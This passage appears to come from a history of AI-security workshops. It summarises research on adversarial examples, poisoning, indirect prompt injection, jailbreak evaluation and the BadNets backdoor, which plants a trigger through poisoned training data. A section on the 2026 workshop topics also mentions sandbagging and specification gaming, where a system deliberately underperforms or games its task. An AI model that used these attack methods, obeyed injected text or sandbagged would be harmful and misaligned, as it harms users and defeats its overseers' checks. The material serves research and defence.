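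At AISec a year later, Yali Du and colleagues presented an attack that needed far fewer queries because the picture did not have to look innocent. According to the summary in ACM's *AISec ’18* (2018), they started from a plain grey image and needed 1,701 queries on average to make a standard image classifier give any answer they chose, with a 100% success rate. They also fooled two commercial services, one for recognizing food and one for recognizing animals. The changes were visible, which would be a serious problem for the attacker if a moderator checked the picture, but not if no person ever looked at it.

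The other paper was about poisoning. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-Gradient Optimization*, wanted to calculate the most harmful training example instead of guessing it. Let p be the poisoned example, let w(p) be the weights that result from training on data that include p, and let V be the loss on clean test data. The attacker's problem is:

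maximize V(w(p)) over p

This is harder than evasion because the attacker cannot see the effect of p without training the model. They need the gradient of V with respect to p, which measures how a small change to the example would affect the trained model. Earlier poisoning attacks of this kind mostly targeted simpler models, which have convenient formulas.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards p at each training step. If p is 10, w goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71. After three steps w is always 0.271 times p, so raising p by 1 would raise the final weight by 0.271. For a neural network, the attacker has to trace this effect back through every step of training, which normally means storing all the weights at each step.

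Back-gradient optimization stores only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones as needed by running the training in reverse. In the example, if the final weight is 2.71 and p is 10, the weight before the last step was (2.71 − 1) / 0.9 = 1.9. The reversal is only approximate for large networks. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to repeat the training many times while improving p, and it requires good knowledge of how the victim will train the model.

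The same programme had two defences against poisoning. One relied on records of where each piece of training data came from. The other, by Chang Liu, Bo Li, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Alina Oprea, was a form of linear regression designed to withstand poisoned data. It apparently won the best paper award, since Oprea's biography in AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) credits her with a best paper award at the 2017 workshop, where this was her only paper.

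### Prompt injection

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended this line of work to language models with a paper on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for someone else's assistant to process, without interacting with the model directly. The attack works because the model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the outside text as one sequence of words, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

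Security researchers already knew this kind of problem from databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor can type in a command. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the input separately. Language models don't separate the two as firmly, because the same network processes both and any part of the text can affect its output.

Later workshops covered both attacks and defences. In 2024, Dario Pasquini and colleagues presented a method that uses optimization, rather than manual writing, to find text that triggers a prompt injection. Three of the 24 papers at the 18th workshop, in 2025, had "prompt injection" or "prompt injections" in their titles, and two more were about jailbreaks. One team made injections more effective by poisoning the data used to train a model's behaviour. Another criticized the use of a language model to detect injections,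 much as Carlini and Wagner had criticized detectors for images. Carlini and Wagner also helped develop a defence that adds to the input a few specially trained tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

One of the 2026 keynotes, by Boris Köpf of Microsoft, is about defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. His abstract in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) describes information-flow control, in which the system labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, tracks the labels as the agent works, and enforces fixed rules about where data may go. In the example of the email that tells an assistant to forward ten invoices, the system labels the email "untrusted" and the invoices "confidential". A rule that untrusted text may never cause confidential data to leave the company then blocks the transfer, however persuasive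 the email is.

Köpf contrasts this with defences that only work with some probability, and with asking a person to approve every important action, which removes much of the benefit of an agent. The difficulty is choosing the rules. The same rule would stop the assistant from sending a customer a copy of their own invoice when they ask for it, so someone has to define the exceptions.

Pasquini returned in 2026 with a paper, written with Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, that proposes using prompt injection as a defence against language models that carry out cyberattacks. A defender can put instructions where an attacking agent is likely to read them, to mislead or stop it. The defence depends on prompt injection remaining unsolved, because attackers could also use any method that protects an honest company's agents. The paper won one of the workshop's two Distinguished Paper Awards.

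### What the papers were about

The table compares five programmes by subject. "AI as a tool" means work that uses AI to protect or attack a system. "Attacks on AI" includes defences against them. Attacks that reveal private training data count as privacy. The counts for 2008 to 2025 are the author's own and are based mostly on titles, while the 2026 figures follow the organizers' division into two sessions.

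| Year | Papers | AI as a tool | Attacks on AI | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 2017 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 2026 | 39 | 15 | 24, including the privacy of AI | No separate count |

Another reader might sort one or two papers a year differently. For example, a 2025 paper on making image watermarks harder to remove is under "attacks on AI", but it could also count as AI used for security. The figures for 2017 leave out three lightning talks, one of which was about privacy.

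The share of papers about attacks on AI rose from one in nine to more than half in 2017, then fell to three of nine in 2018. The other papers that year included work on finding software bugs, detecting fraud and breaking CAPTCHAs. With so few papers a year, a handful of reviewers' decisions can change the proportions. The number of papers that used AI as a tool hardly changed between 2008 and 2025, so most of the workshop's growth came from the other two subjects.

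The topics of the privacy papers also changed. The one in 2008 was about people's own rules for security and privacy, and one of those in 2014 was about inferring someone's movements from sensors in a building. All seven in 2025 were about data used by AI systems. Three were about "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a model after training, for example because a person has withdrawn consent.

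The 2025 programme would have had 7 papers on AI for security and 17 on the security and privacy of AI if sorted the way the organizers sorted the 2026 papers. The share that used AI as a tool therefore rose from 29% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. It may have risen because AI agents can now carry out parts of a cyberattack themselves, which gives researchers a new tool to study. However, different people or groups sorted the two years' papers, so the actual increase could be smaller.

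### The 2026 workshop

AISec is due to meet in The Hague on 15 November 2026. The morning session has 15 posters on AI used in security and privacy, and the afternoon session has 24 on the security and privacy of AI. All 39 papers go into the proceedings, but only eight get talks, which last ten minutes each. Posters let the workshop accept far more papers without adding a day, and they give authors time to talk individually with people from the other field. But they also make it easier for visitors to look only at subjects they already know.

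For 2026, AISec accepts original research, position papers, systematization papers and, for the first time, benchmark papers, which propose a standard test for comparing methods. A benchmark paper must include a working link to the benchmark when it is submitted, or the organizers reject it. They only encourage other authors to share their materials. The stricter rule makes sense because a benchmark is of little use if nobody else can run it, whereas reviewers can judge a new attack partly from its description.

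*ScopeBench* and *Trojan Hippo Bench* were runners-up for the 2026 awards. *ScopeBench* tests whether agents stay within the agreed limits of a security exercise when under pressure to reach a goal. *Trojan Hippo Bench*, which Wagner again co-authored, is about attacks that stay in an agent's memory. In 2024 and 2025, the reviewers chose one best paper from all submissions. The winners were papers on a method for copying a model by querying it (2024) and a system for research on phishing emails (2025). In 2026, the workshop chairs and steering committee instead chose one winner for each theme from the papers selected for talks. The second winner, by Kobe Sauwens and colleagues at KU Leuven, is about data leaks in tools for protecting language models or jailbreaking them automatically.

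All four types of paper are archival, and the call no longer mentions the presentation-only papers of 2017, so a machine learning researcher with a strong result has to choose between AISec and a larger conference. Authors in 2017 had a date for responding to reviews, but the 2026 schedule lists none and leaves only two days between the review deadline and the decisions.

Authors must also include a paragraph stating whether, and how much, they used generative AI in their research or writing, even if they used none. This paragraph does not count towards the page limit. Reviewers must make a similar declaration about their reviews. The organizers allow such tools within ACM's general policies, but warn reviewers that giving an AI tool any part of a submission may break confidentiality. They describe no way of checking the statements.

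The programme committee now has more than 140 members, about five times as many as in 2017. The organizers thank the most helpful members with "distinctions" based on measurements of their reviewing. They have published the program that computes these and point out that it does not use a language model.

The largest change to the list of topics is a new group on AI safety and trustworthiness. The 2025 list had one entry on the safety and ethics of generative AI, while the new group has ten entries, including tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on autonomous agents, and ways for people to supervise AI systems. It also includes "specification gaming", in which a system meets the literal terms of its task but defeats the purpose, and "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging differs from the threats in most earlier AISec papers, where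 the opponent was a person who wanted to misuse or mislead a model, because the model itself may be the opponent and testers have to find out what it can do without relying on its cooperation.

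## The Deep Learning and Security Workshop at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

The Deep Learning and Security Workshop met alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy every year from 2018 to 2025. AISec, which covered the same subject, had already run for almost ten years when the workshop began. The workshop's founders asked mainly for papers that used deep learning to protect computers, but many of the papers they accepted were about fooling deep learning systems.

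### The first workshop

The first workshop took place in San Francisco on 24 May 2018. Nikolaos Vasiloglou of the security company Symantec chaired it, and Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia chaired the programme committee. Their call for papers, in IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018), was aimed at researchers who wanted to apply deep learning to security problems such as detecting malware and phishing. Only one of its seven research questions mentioned adversaries, and it was about whether deep learning might cope with them better than older methods. The committees had broader interests, with Dawn Song of Berkeley and Goodfellow on the steering committee and Biggio and Papernot reviewing papers.

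The organizers accepted 21 papers. At least nine dealt with adversarial examples, according to a count Evans made for his keynote. Others were about recognizing computer users by their mouse movements, or spotting web addresses that imitate real ones with look-alike letters. The proceedings, published by IEEE (2018), contain 19 of the papers. The other two were non-archival extended abstracts of up to four pages. At least seven of the 19 had an author at a company, such as Sophos, Intel or Google.

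The first workshop, in 2018, drew about 153 people, nearly as many as the 160 at the symposium's other five workshops combined (Ciocarlie, 2018, *IEEE Computer Society Symposium on Security and Privacy Workshops Report 2018*). Song opened the day with a keynote called "AI and Security: Lessons, Challenges and Future Directions". Goodfellow gave an overview of research on adversarial examples after lunch, and Evans closed the programme by asking whether researchers had defined them properly.

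### Evans on the definition of an adversarial example

Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, began with the Trojan horse. The Trojans classified it as a gift, but it was really an invading army. A malware detector makes the same mistake when it labels a program harmless and the program then attacks the victim's computer. Evans compared two ways to define such mistakes. In both, the attacker starts with an input x and wants a new input x′ to which the classifier f gives a chosen label t. The definitions differ in what x′ must have in common with x:

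oracle definition: f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x)

distance definition: f(x′) = t and D(x, x′) ≤ e

B is the behaviour that matters, such as what a program does when it runs, and the "oracle" is whatever can check that behaviour. D is a simple measure of distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. Evans named the distance definition after Biggio. It assumes that a small change never alters what the input really is, and six of the nine papers used it.

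Evans had three objections to the distance definition. One was that every model with a boundary between two answers has adversarial examples, so researchers learn little about a model by finding some. On the four-pixel classifier, a picture with a score of 0.01 becomes a "dog" if each pixel changes by 0.0013. Diagrams make such cases look rare because they show two dimensions, with most points far from any boundary. Evans argued that with thousands of dimensions, every input lies close to a boundary with every other class.

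He also called the distance limit a very unnatural restriction on an attacker. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, tilt it or put a thick frame around it. Each edit greatly changes many pixels, but people still recognize the photograph.

Evans's last objection was that the definition counts all adversarial examples equally, although some are much easier to find. He ran ZOO, the query attack from AISec, on a standard collection of small colour photographs. It needed 60,378 queries per picture on average, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest pictures. With white-box access, a different attack took 82 steps on average and 3.6 for the 20 easiest. An attacker who needs any 20 disguised pictures will look for easy ones. In the white-box test, choosing them by a simple rule took 1.22 times as much work as the best possible choice, while choosing at random took 20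 times as much. The average therefore overstates a model's safety against this attacker.

Evans thought definitions also influence which defences people invent. If attackers can make only small changes, the obvious defence is to erase small changes, as his group's feature squeezing does. He conjectured that for every attack limited by distance, some squeezer works against it, but he called the conjecture "vacuous". It doesn't much help a defender who has to choose a squeezer before seeing the attack.

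The oracle definition does not make defence any easier. Evans's program for disguising malicious PDF files, which he had already shown at Stanford, followed this definition. Lowering the detector's alarm threshold did not stop the program, which found variants that scored below the new threshold. Hiding the score also failed, because a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" was enough to guide the search. Evans concluded that defenders should plan for an attacker's goals and abilities instead of trying to block particular attacks.

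The distance definition is practical because a computer can immediately measure the distance between two pictures. Checking whether a picture still shows a cat requires a person, and checking a program requires running it on a virtual machine. Two laboratories that use the same distance limit can also compare their results.

The talk's title was a joke about the field. At the end, Evans applied his scheme to academic research. Conferences and researchers having fun label it "awesome", but he put only a question mark for its value to systems and society. He had extrapolated from Google Scholar that about 1,240 papers on adversarial examples would appear in 2018. He also recalled Ali Rahimi's speech at NIPS comparing machine learning to alchemy. Evans pointed out that alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. They were wrong, but their work led to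 modern chemistry.

### Making a recording transcribe as something else

The best paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), used the distance definition. Carlini and Wagner changed recordings so slightly that they sounded almost the same, but a speech recognition program transcribed them as any phrase the attacker chose. They had white-box access to the program, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. They counted an attack as a success only if the transcription matched the target phrase exactly. Making the program write "sentense" instead of "sentence" would do little for an attacker.

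Speech is harder to attack than pictures because the network does not choose from a fixed list of answers. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, a space and a "blank". To turn the frames into text, the program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb". Many sequences of frames therefore produce the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs.

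Take a recording with two frames and the target "a". The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all produce it. Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5 in the first frame and 0.4 in the second, and gives a blank 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of the target is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52. The loss is the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.65, and it falls as the target becomes more likely. Programmers already use this loss, called CTC, to train speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner kept the network fixed and changed the sound:

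minimize size(d)² + c · L(x + d, t) over d, subject to loudness(d) − loudness(x) ≤ m

Here x is the recording, d is the added sound, t is the target phrase and L is the CTC loss. As in the attack on detectors, c balances the attack's success against keeping the change small. The attacker starts with a high limit m on d, finds a d that works, then lowers m and repeats until the search fails.

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness in decibels, computed as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the signal's peak. A difference of −20 dB means that the peak of the added sound is a tenth of the recording's peak. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean difference of −31 dB, which they compared to the gap between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The difference was between −15 and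 −45 dB for 95% of the attacks. An attack run alone took about an hour on a single graphics card, but running ten together reduced the time to a few minutes each.

They then improved the loss. The CTC loss keeps falling as a letter becomes more certain, even when the program already transcribes it as intended, so the search wastes some of the permitted change. Their new loss for each frame drops to zero once the wanted character is the most likely one. They also gave each character its own weight c, because some are harder to produce than others. The new loss requires knowing which character belongs in which frame, so they first ran the CTC attack and reused the sequence it found.

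| Attack | Mean difference | Peak of the added sound, relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, improved loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |

The quieter result is certain to work only if the program picks the most likely character in each frame ("greedy" decoding). If the program instead compares many sequences, its transcription is often close to the target but not identical.

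The perfect success rate also applies only when the sound file goes straight into the program. Carlini and Wagner did not play their recordings through a loudspeaker, in which case echoes and the microphone would have altered the sound. They expected later researchers to overcome this limit and the need for white-box access, as had happened with images. The decibel measure is rough too, because it uses only the peak, so a single click and a constant hiss can get the same number.

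### Changes from 2019 to 2024

From the second workshop on, the call for papers gave equal weight to using deep learning for security and to the security of deep learning. The 2019 keynotes covered both. A speaker from Microsoft Research talked about using machine learning to find bugs in programs, and Carlini talked about progress in adversarial machine learning. In an abstract published by IEEE, Carlini wrote that the field was "undeniably" making progress, although progress is hard to measure when there is an adversary. He argued that both attackers and defenders could make faster and more meaningful progress, but did not list his proposals in the abstract.

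The two keynotes of 2021 illustrated the choice between Evans's definitions. Sadia Afroz of the antivirus company Avast had attacked commercial malware detectors. She wrote in IEEE's *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2021) that academic attacks aimed only at the machine learning model fail against real antivirus products. Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich spoke about proving that certain attacks on a model cannot succeed. Such a proof requires specifying exactly which changes the attacker can make, so his work depends on the kind of limit that Evans called unnatural.

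The organizers added privacy to the workshop's name in 2023. IEEE (2022) still listed it as the Deep Learning and Security Workshop, while the next year's page is IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023). The old abbreviation, DLS, lasted until DLSP replaced it in 2024. The organizers also changed what authors could present without using up a result:

| Years | In the proceedings | Outside the proceedings |
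|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Papers of up to six pages | Extended abstracts of up to four pages |
| 2019–2022 | Papers of up to six pages | Nothing |
| 2023 | Papers of up to six pages | Presentations of published work |
| 2024–2025 | Papers of up to six pages | Extended abstracts of up to three pages |

Carlini was gloomier when he returned in 2024 to give a keynote called "We are not prepared". In his abstract, published in IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024), he wrote that researchers had made attacks much more practical but had made considerably less progress on defences. After a decade of work, they still could not classify handwritten digits under attack more accurately than LeNet-5, a network from 1998, classifies ordinary ones. He also complained that top conferences, including the symposium that hosted the workshop, kept accepting "obviously incorrect" defences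 against adversarial examples.

### The eighth workshop

The eighth workshop, on 15 May 2025, had ten full papers and six extended abstracts. All were presented as posters, and the full papers also got ten-minute talks. According to IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025), authors could submit an abstract to another venue at the same time if that venue allowed it. The organizers encouraged "visionary ideas" for the abstract track, which suits an argument or plan not yet supported by experiments.

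The ten talks were split into three sessions, with four on machine learning for security, three on security for machine learning, and three on generative AI (models that produce text or images). The organisers promised one best paper award in their call for papers, but the programme lists two winners. Qian and colleagues used language models to detect malicious Android apps. Rossi and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text or picture was in a model's training data.

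Two of the three keynote speakers, Yuan Tian of UCLA and Anoop Singhal of the US standards institute NIST, wanted researchers to look beyond single models. Tian said most security guidance covers individual components, but AI applications now take in live data and call long chains of other tools. In the other keynote, Wagner listed prompt injection and secure agents among the problems where researchers could contribute.

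### Why attacks on language models are harder to study

One of the six abstracts was "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made the full argument. Carlini was again one of the authors. ICML published a version in 2026 under the blunter title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", which the workshop's archival track would have ruled out. (LLMs are large language models.)

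They start from the point that researchers have not solved even the simple problem of small changes to pictures. The problem is less clearly defined for language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than a set limit, such as 8/255, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output but has not found an interesting weakness.

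Jailbreaking also has no natural limit on the attacker. In an image attack, the new picture has to stay close to the original in some way, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. But a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt, so a jailbreak has no original prompt to stay close to. People who study jailbreaks have adopted what Evans calls the oracle definition without having a reliable oracle.

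Attacks are also harder to find. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the gradient is a poor guide to which changes will work. Researchers often search for a prompt that makes the model begin with "Sure, I can help you with that", an imperfect proxy for a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger attacks by hand than programs did. Defenders therefore cannot search automatically for the worst case and tend to train against attacks they already know.

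Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this can make a weak defence look perfect. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful answers, and a defender uses a copy of it as a filter. The filter blocks those 90. The judge then flags none of the remaining ten, so the defence scores 100% even though ten harmful answers get through. A defence can also score well by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, which depends on what each user wants. Many leading models run on company servers and change without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

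A fair test of membership inference needs texts that were in the training data and similar texts that were not, but companies rarely publish their training data. If researchers collect the second group later, its texts may mention later events, and a program can separate the groups by date without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr, two of whom also worked on the abstract, presented a full paper on such "blind" methods at the same workshop.

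Rando and colleagues considered several objections. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because the model only has to avoid certain answers rather than classify every picture correctly. They replied that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accepted that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but thought the worst case had barely improved.

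They recommended that authors say whether they are studying a real danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can define "harm" exactly. For scientific understanding, they wanted narrow, formal problems like the distance limit on images. Evans had criticized that limit as a poor description of real attackers. They agreed that it was a simplification but valued it because it let researchers compare results.

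The 2026 title claims more than the argument supports, because tests too weak to show progress can't show a lack of it either. The complaint about definitions is also weaker for prompt injection, where a successful attack can be obvious, such as when the assistant sends an email it should not have sent.

### The workshop on secure agents

The Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop is not among the seven workshops that IEEE (2026) lists for the symposium's workshop day on 21 May 2026. It is not on the 2027 list either, although IEEE seems to have copied most of that list from the year before. Both lists include SAGAI, a workshop on the security of AI agents.

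SAGAI began in 2024 as "Security Architectures for GenAI Systems" and met on the same day as the seventh Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop. IEEE's *Call for Papers Security Architectures for GenAI Systems (SAGAI) 2024* (2024) invited work on generative models and the systems built around them, including protection against prompt injection, checks on a model's output, and safe ways for a model to use tools or work with other models. SAGAI allowed papers of up to ten pages, four more than the older workshop did, and published every accepted paper in the IEEE proceedings.

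They excluded methods for training a model or choosing its training data, including defences against poisoning, because many other meetings covered these. For example, an author could propose a system that checks every payment an assistant tries to make, but not a way of training the assistant to ignore suspicious requests.

By 2025 the workshop's name had become "Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence". The organizers that year were Earlence Fernandes, John Mitchell, Khawaja Shams, Mihai Christodorescu and Somesh Jha, who had also helped organize the 2017 meeting at Stanford. On the workshop's IEEE page, they wrote that the security problems of agents can be solved only by considering the model together with the ordinary software around it. They replaced presentations of reviewed papers with invited talks and discussions, much as at Dagstuhl, and planned to write a document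 on the main research challenges. In 2026 the workshop took submissions again, through IEEE's *Secure Agents for Generative Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI 2026)* (2026).

SAGAI covers only part of what the older workshop did. Researchers could present a new defence against prompt injection there or at the Stanford meeting a month later. A paper on poisoned training data or on detecting malware with a neural network has no obvious place among the symposium's 2026 workshops, but would still fit at AISec.

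## Robustness and security workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

On 8 December 2017, ten years after the meeting at Whistler, NIPS hosted a workshop called Machine Learning and Computer Security in Long Beach, California. At least one of the three main machine learning conferences held a workshop on attacks every year from then until 2024. Unlike AISec, these workshops did not form one series. Their titles, organizers and rules kept changing, and most had no formal proceedings.

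### The 2017 workshop

Steinhardt and colleagues, who organized the workshop, gave three reasons why machine learning lacked the clear attack models and security proofs of older areas of computer security. Attackers can reach a learning system in many ways. The system's owners often cannot trace where the data came from, so they cannot tell where an attack might enter. Researchers had no formal definition of security that suited such systems, although participants at Dagstuhl had called for one in 2012.

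In their *Call for Papers*, the organizers asked authors to explain how their work related to security, for example by describing the attacker. They accepted new work of up to four pages and, in an "encore" track, published papers of any length. A security researcher could therefore present a paper at NIPS that had appeared at CCS the month before. Seven of the 13 reviewers came from Berkeley, and the other six came from four other American universities.

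Speakers discussed attacks on models, detecting intruders in cloud services, and AI in international security. NIPS also ran a contest between attacks and defences that year. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the award for best defence paper for a way to train networks so that small changes to an input provably don't alter the answer. Three researchers at New York University won the award for best attack paper for a paper on backdoors.

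### How BadNets plants a backdoor

Training a large network can take weeks on many graphics cards, so people often pay a cloud company to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, asked what a dishonest trainer could do. In their main scenario, the user sends the trainer a data set and the design of a network, and gets back the weights. She has kept some labelled pictures to herself and accepts the network only if it does well on them. The attacker therefore has two goals:

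accuracy of F on the user's own pictures ≥ a

F(x) = the attacker's label, whenever x contains the trigger

Here F is the network that the attacker returns and a is the lowest accuracy that the user will accept. The attacker may interfere with the training in any way but cannot change the network's design, because the user would notice. This rules out the easy solution of adding a second network that detects the trigger, so the same set of weights has to perform the user's task and detect the trigger.

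Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data. They copied randomly chosen training pictures, added a trigger to the copies, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained a network on the original pictures and the copies together.

The four-pixel classifier shows why the user's test doesn't help. Add a fifth pixel in a corner that is black in every ordinary picture, so x₅ = 0. Poisoned copies of cats, with x₅ = 1 and the label "dog", would teach the classifier a negative weight for that pixel, perhaps −5:

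s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ − 5x₅

Every ordinary picture gets the same score as before. The cat (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) still scores 0.5, but with the corner pixel fully lit it scores −4.5. The other four pixels can add at most 3, so any picture with the trigger is classified as a "dog".

In the first real test, Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that was otherwise always dark. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the pictures with the trigger, and the error rate on ordinary pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also trained a network to add one to any digit that came with the trigger, so that a 3 became a 4. A linear classifier could not learn this rule, because a trigger pixel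 only adds a constant to its score. The deep network had to recognize the digit correctly before adding one, and it failed only 0.56% of the time.

### The traffic-sign test

Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds and classifies road signs in photographs taken from a car. They used 8,612 American images of stop, speed limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They pasted it onto stop signs in the training images and labelled those signs as speed limits.

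| Network | Average accuracy, no sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no sticker | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoors did some damage that the averages don't show. The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs by 12 points. A user who checked each kind of sign separately might have become suspicious, although she would have had no network without a backdoor to compare it with.

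In another version of the attack, the trigger could produce any wrong answer, and accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a single stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The last test examined what happens when a user downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The sticker still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while a network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 points. The attackers could strengthen the effect by finding the neurons that responded only to the sticker and multiplying the weights leading into them by 20. Accuracy with the sticker then fell to 45.1%, and accuracy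 on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

This attacker is more powerful than most because they control the whole training process. The danger depends on how often people use models from strangers, and Gu and colleagues found that researchers did so routinely. They also expected the problem to outlast adversarial examples, because those exploit mistakes in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas networks are good at learning to treat pictures with a certain sticker differently.

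### The 2018 workshop and adversarial logit pairing

The next workshop, Security in Machine Learning, took place in Montreal on 7 December 2018. Papernot chaired it with Florian Tramèr of Stanford, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for a best paper award and travel. The programme has 27 new papers and three encore papers, on subjects including malware, password guessing and the law (NeurIPS, 2018). A Berkeley group presented black-box attacks on audio systems, which Carlini and Wagner had in May left to later researchers.

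Two of the papers re-tested the same defence. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had started from adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. They added a penalty for treating a picture and its adversarial version differently:

total loss = loss from adversarial training + λ · average of size(f(x) − f(x′))²

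Here x is a picture, x′ is its adversarial version, and f gives the logits, the raw scores for each possible answer before the network turns them into probabilities. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the four-pixel example, the cat scored 0.5 and its adversarial version −0.3, so the penalty would be 0.8² = 0.64. Minimizing the penalty pushes the two scores closer together. But a classifier with all its weights halved would score 0.25 and −0.15, which reduces the penalty to 0.16, and the same picture would still fool it. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, although the rest of the loss discourages this particular way of lowering it.

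Kannan and colleagues tested their defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network give a particular wrong answer. Under these attacks, which took at most ten steps, the network still gave the correct answer 27.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

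In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the search for longer. They first took the code that Kannan and colleagues had released and raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, which reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of the same standard attack and allowed up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker got the chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time, which showed that the defence had slowed the search without removing the adversarial examples.

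Kannan and colleagues counted only attacks that produced a particular wrong answer, because confusing two similar breeds of dog on ImageNet means little. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to this standard, which they accepted was demanding for someone presenting an attack, because it is lenient for someone presenting a defence: the attacker has fewer ways to succeed. When any wrong answer counted, accuracy was 0.1%.

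Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied privately that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-test therefore refuted the robustness claim only for the released model, and outsiders could not check the original 27.9% figure.

### Why the search needs many starting points

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more models, including some trained with two methods from the same paper that need less computation. One of these, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits. The team found that the defences often made the loss bumpy, so it could rise and then fall again within a small change to the picture. An attack that always moves uphill gets stuck on the nearest bump.

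The remedy is to take larger steps and restart from many random points. Suppose one search in 1,000 finds an adversarial example for a certain picture. An attacker needs only one success, but a researcher who runs a single search will almost certainly conclude that the picture is safe. Running 10,000 searches reduces the chance of missing the example to about 1 in 22,000.

| Defence and pictures | Attack | Accuracy left |
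|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, handwritten digits | 40 small steps | 70.6% |
| | 200 larger steps | 39.0% |
| | The same, best of 10,000 starts | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, Tiny ImageNet | 10 small steps | 31.8% |
| | 400 larger steps | 10.0% |
| | The same, best of 100 starts | 3.6% |

Switching to a different attack was no substitute for this. When Mosbach and colleagues also tried the SPSA attack from a single starting point, the digit classifier kept an accuracy of 54.1%. A researcher who ran two standard attacks with ordinary settings would have found both results reassuring.

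Logit pairing did help somewhat when combined with adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% for networks trained on half clean and half adversarial pictures. For networks trained only on adversarial pictures, the gain was 0.2 points, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains were real or their attack was still too weak. The workshop's opening session covered methods that avoid this doubt by proving a minimum accuracy, but these proofs did not yet work at the scale of ImageNet.

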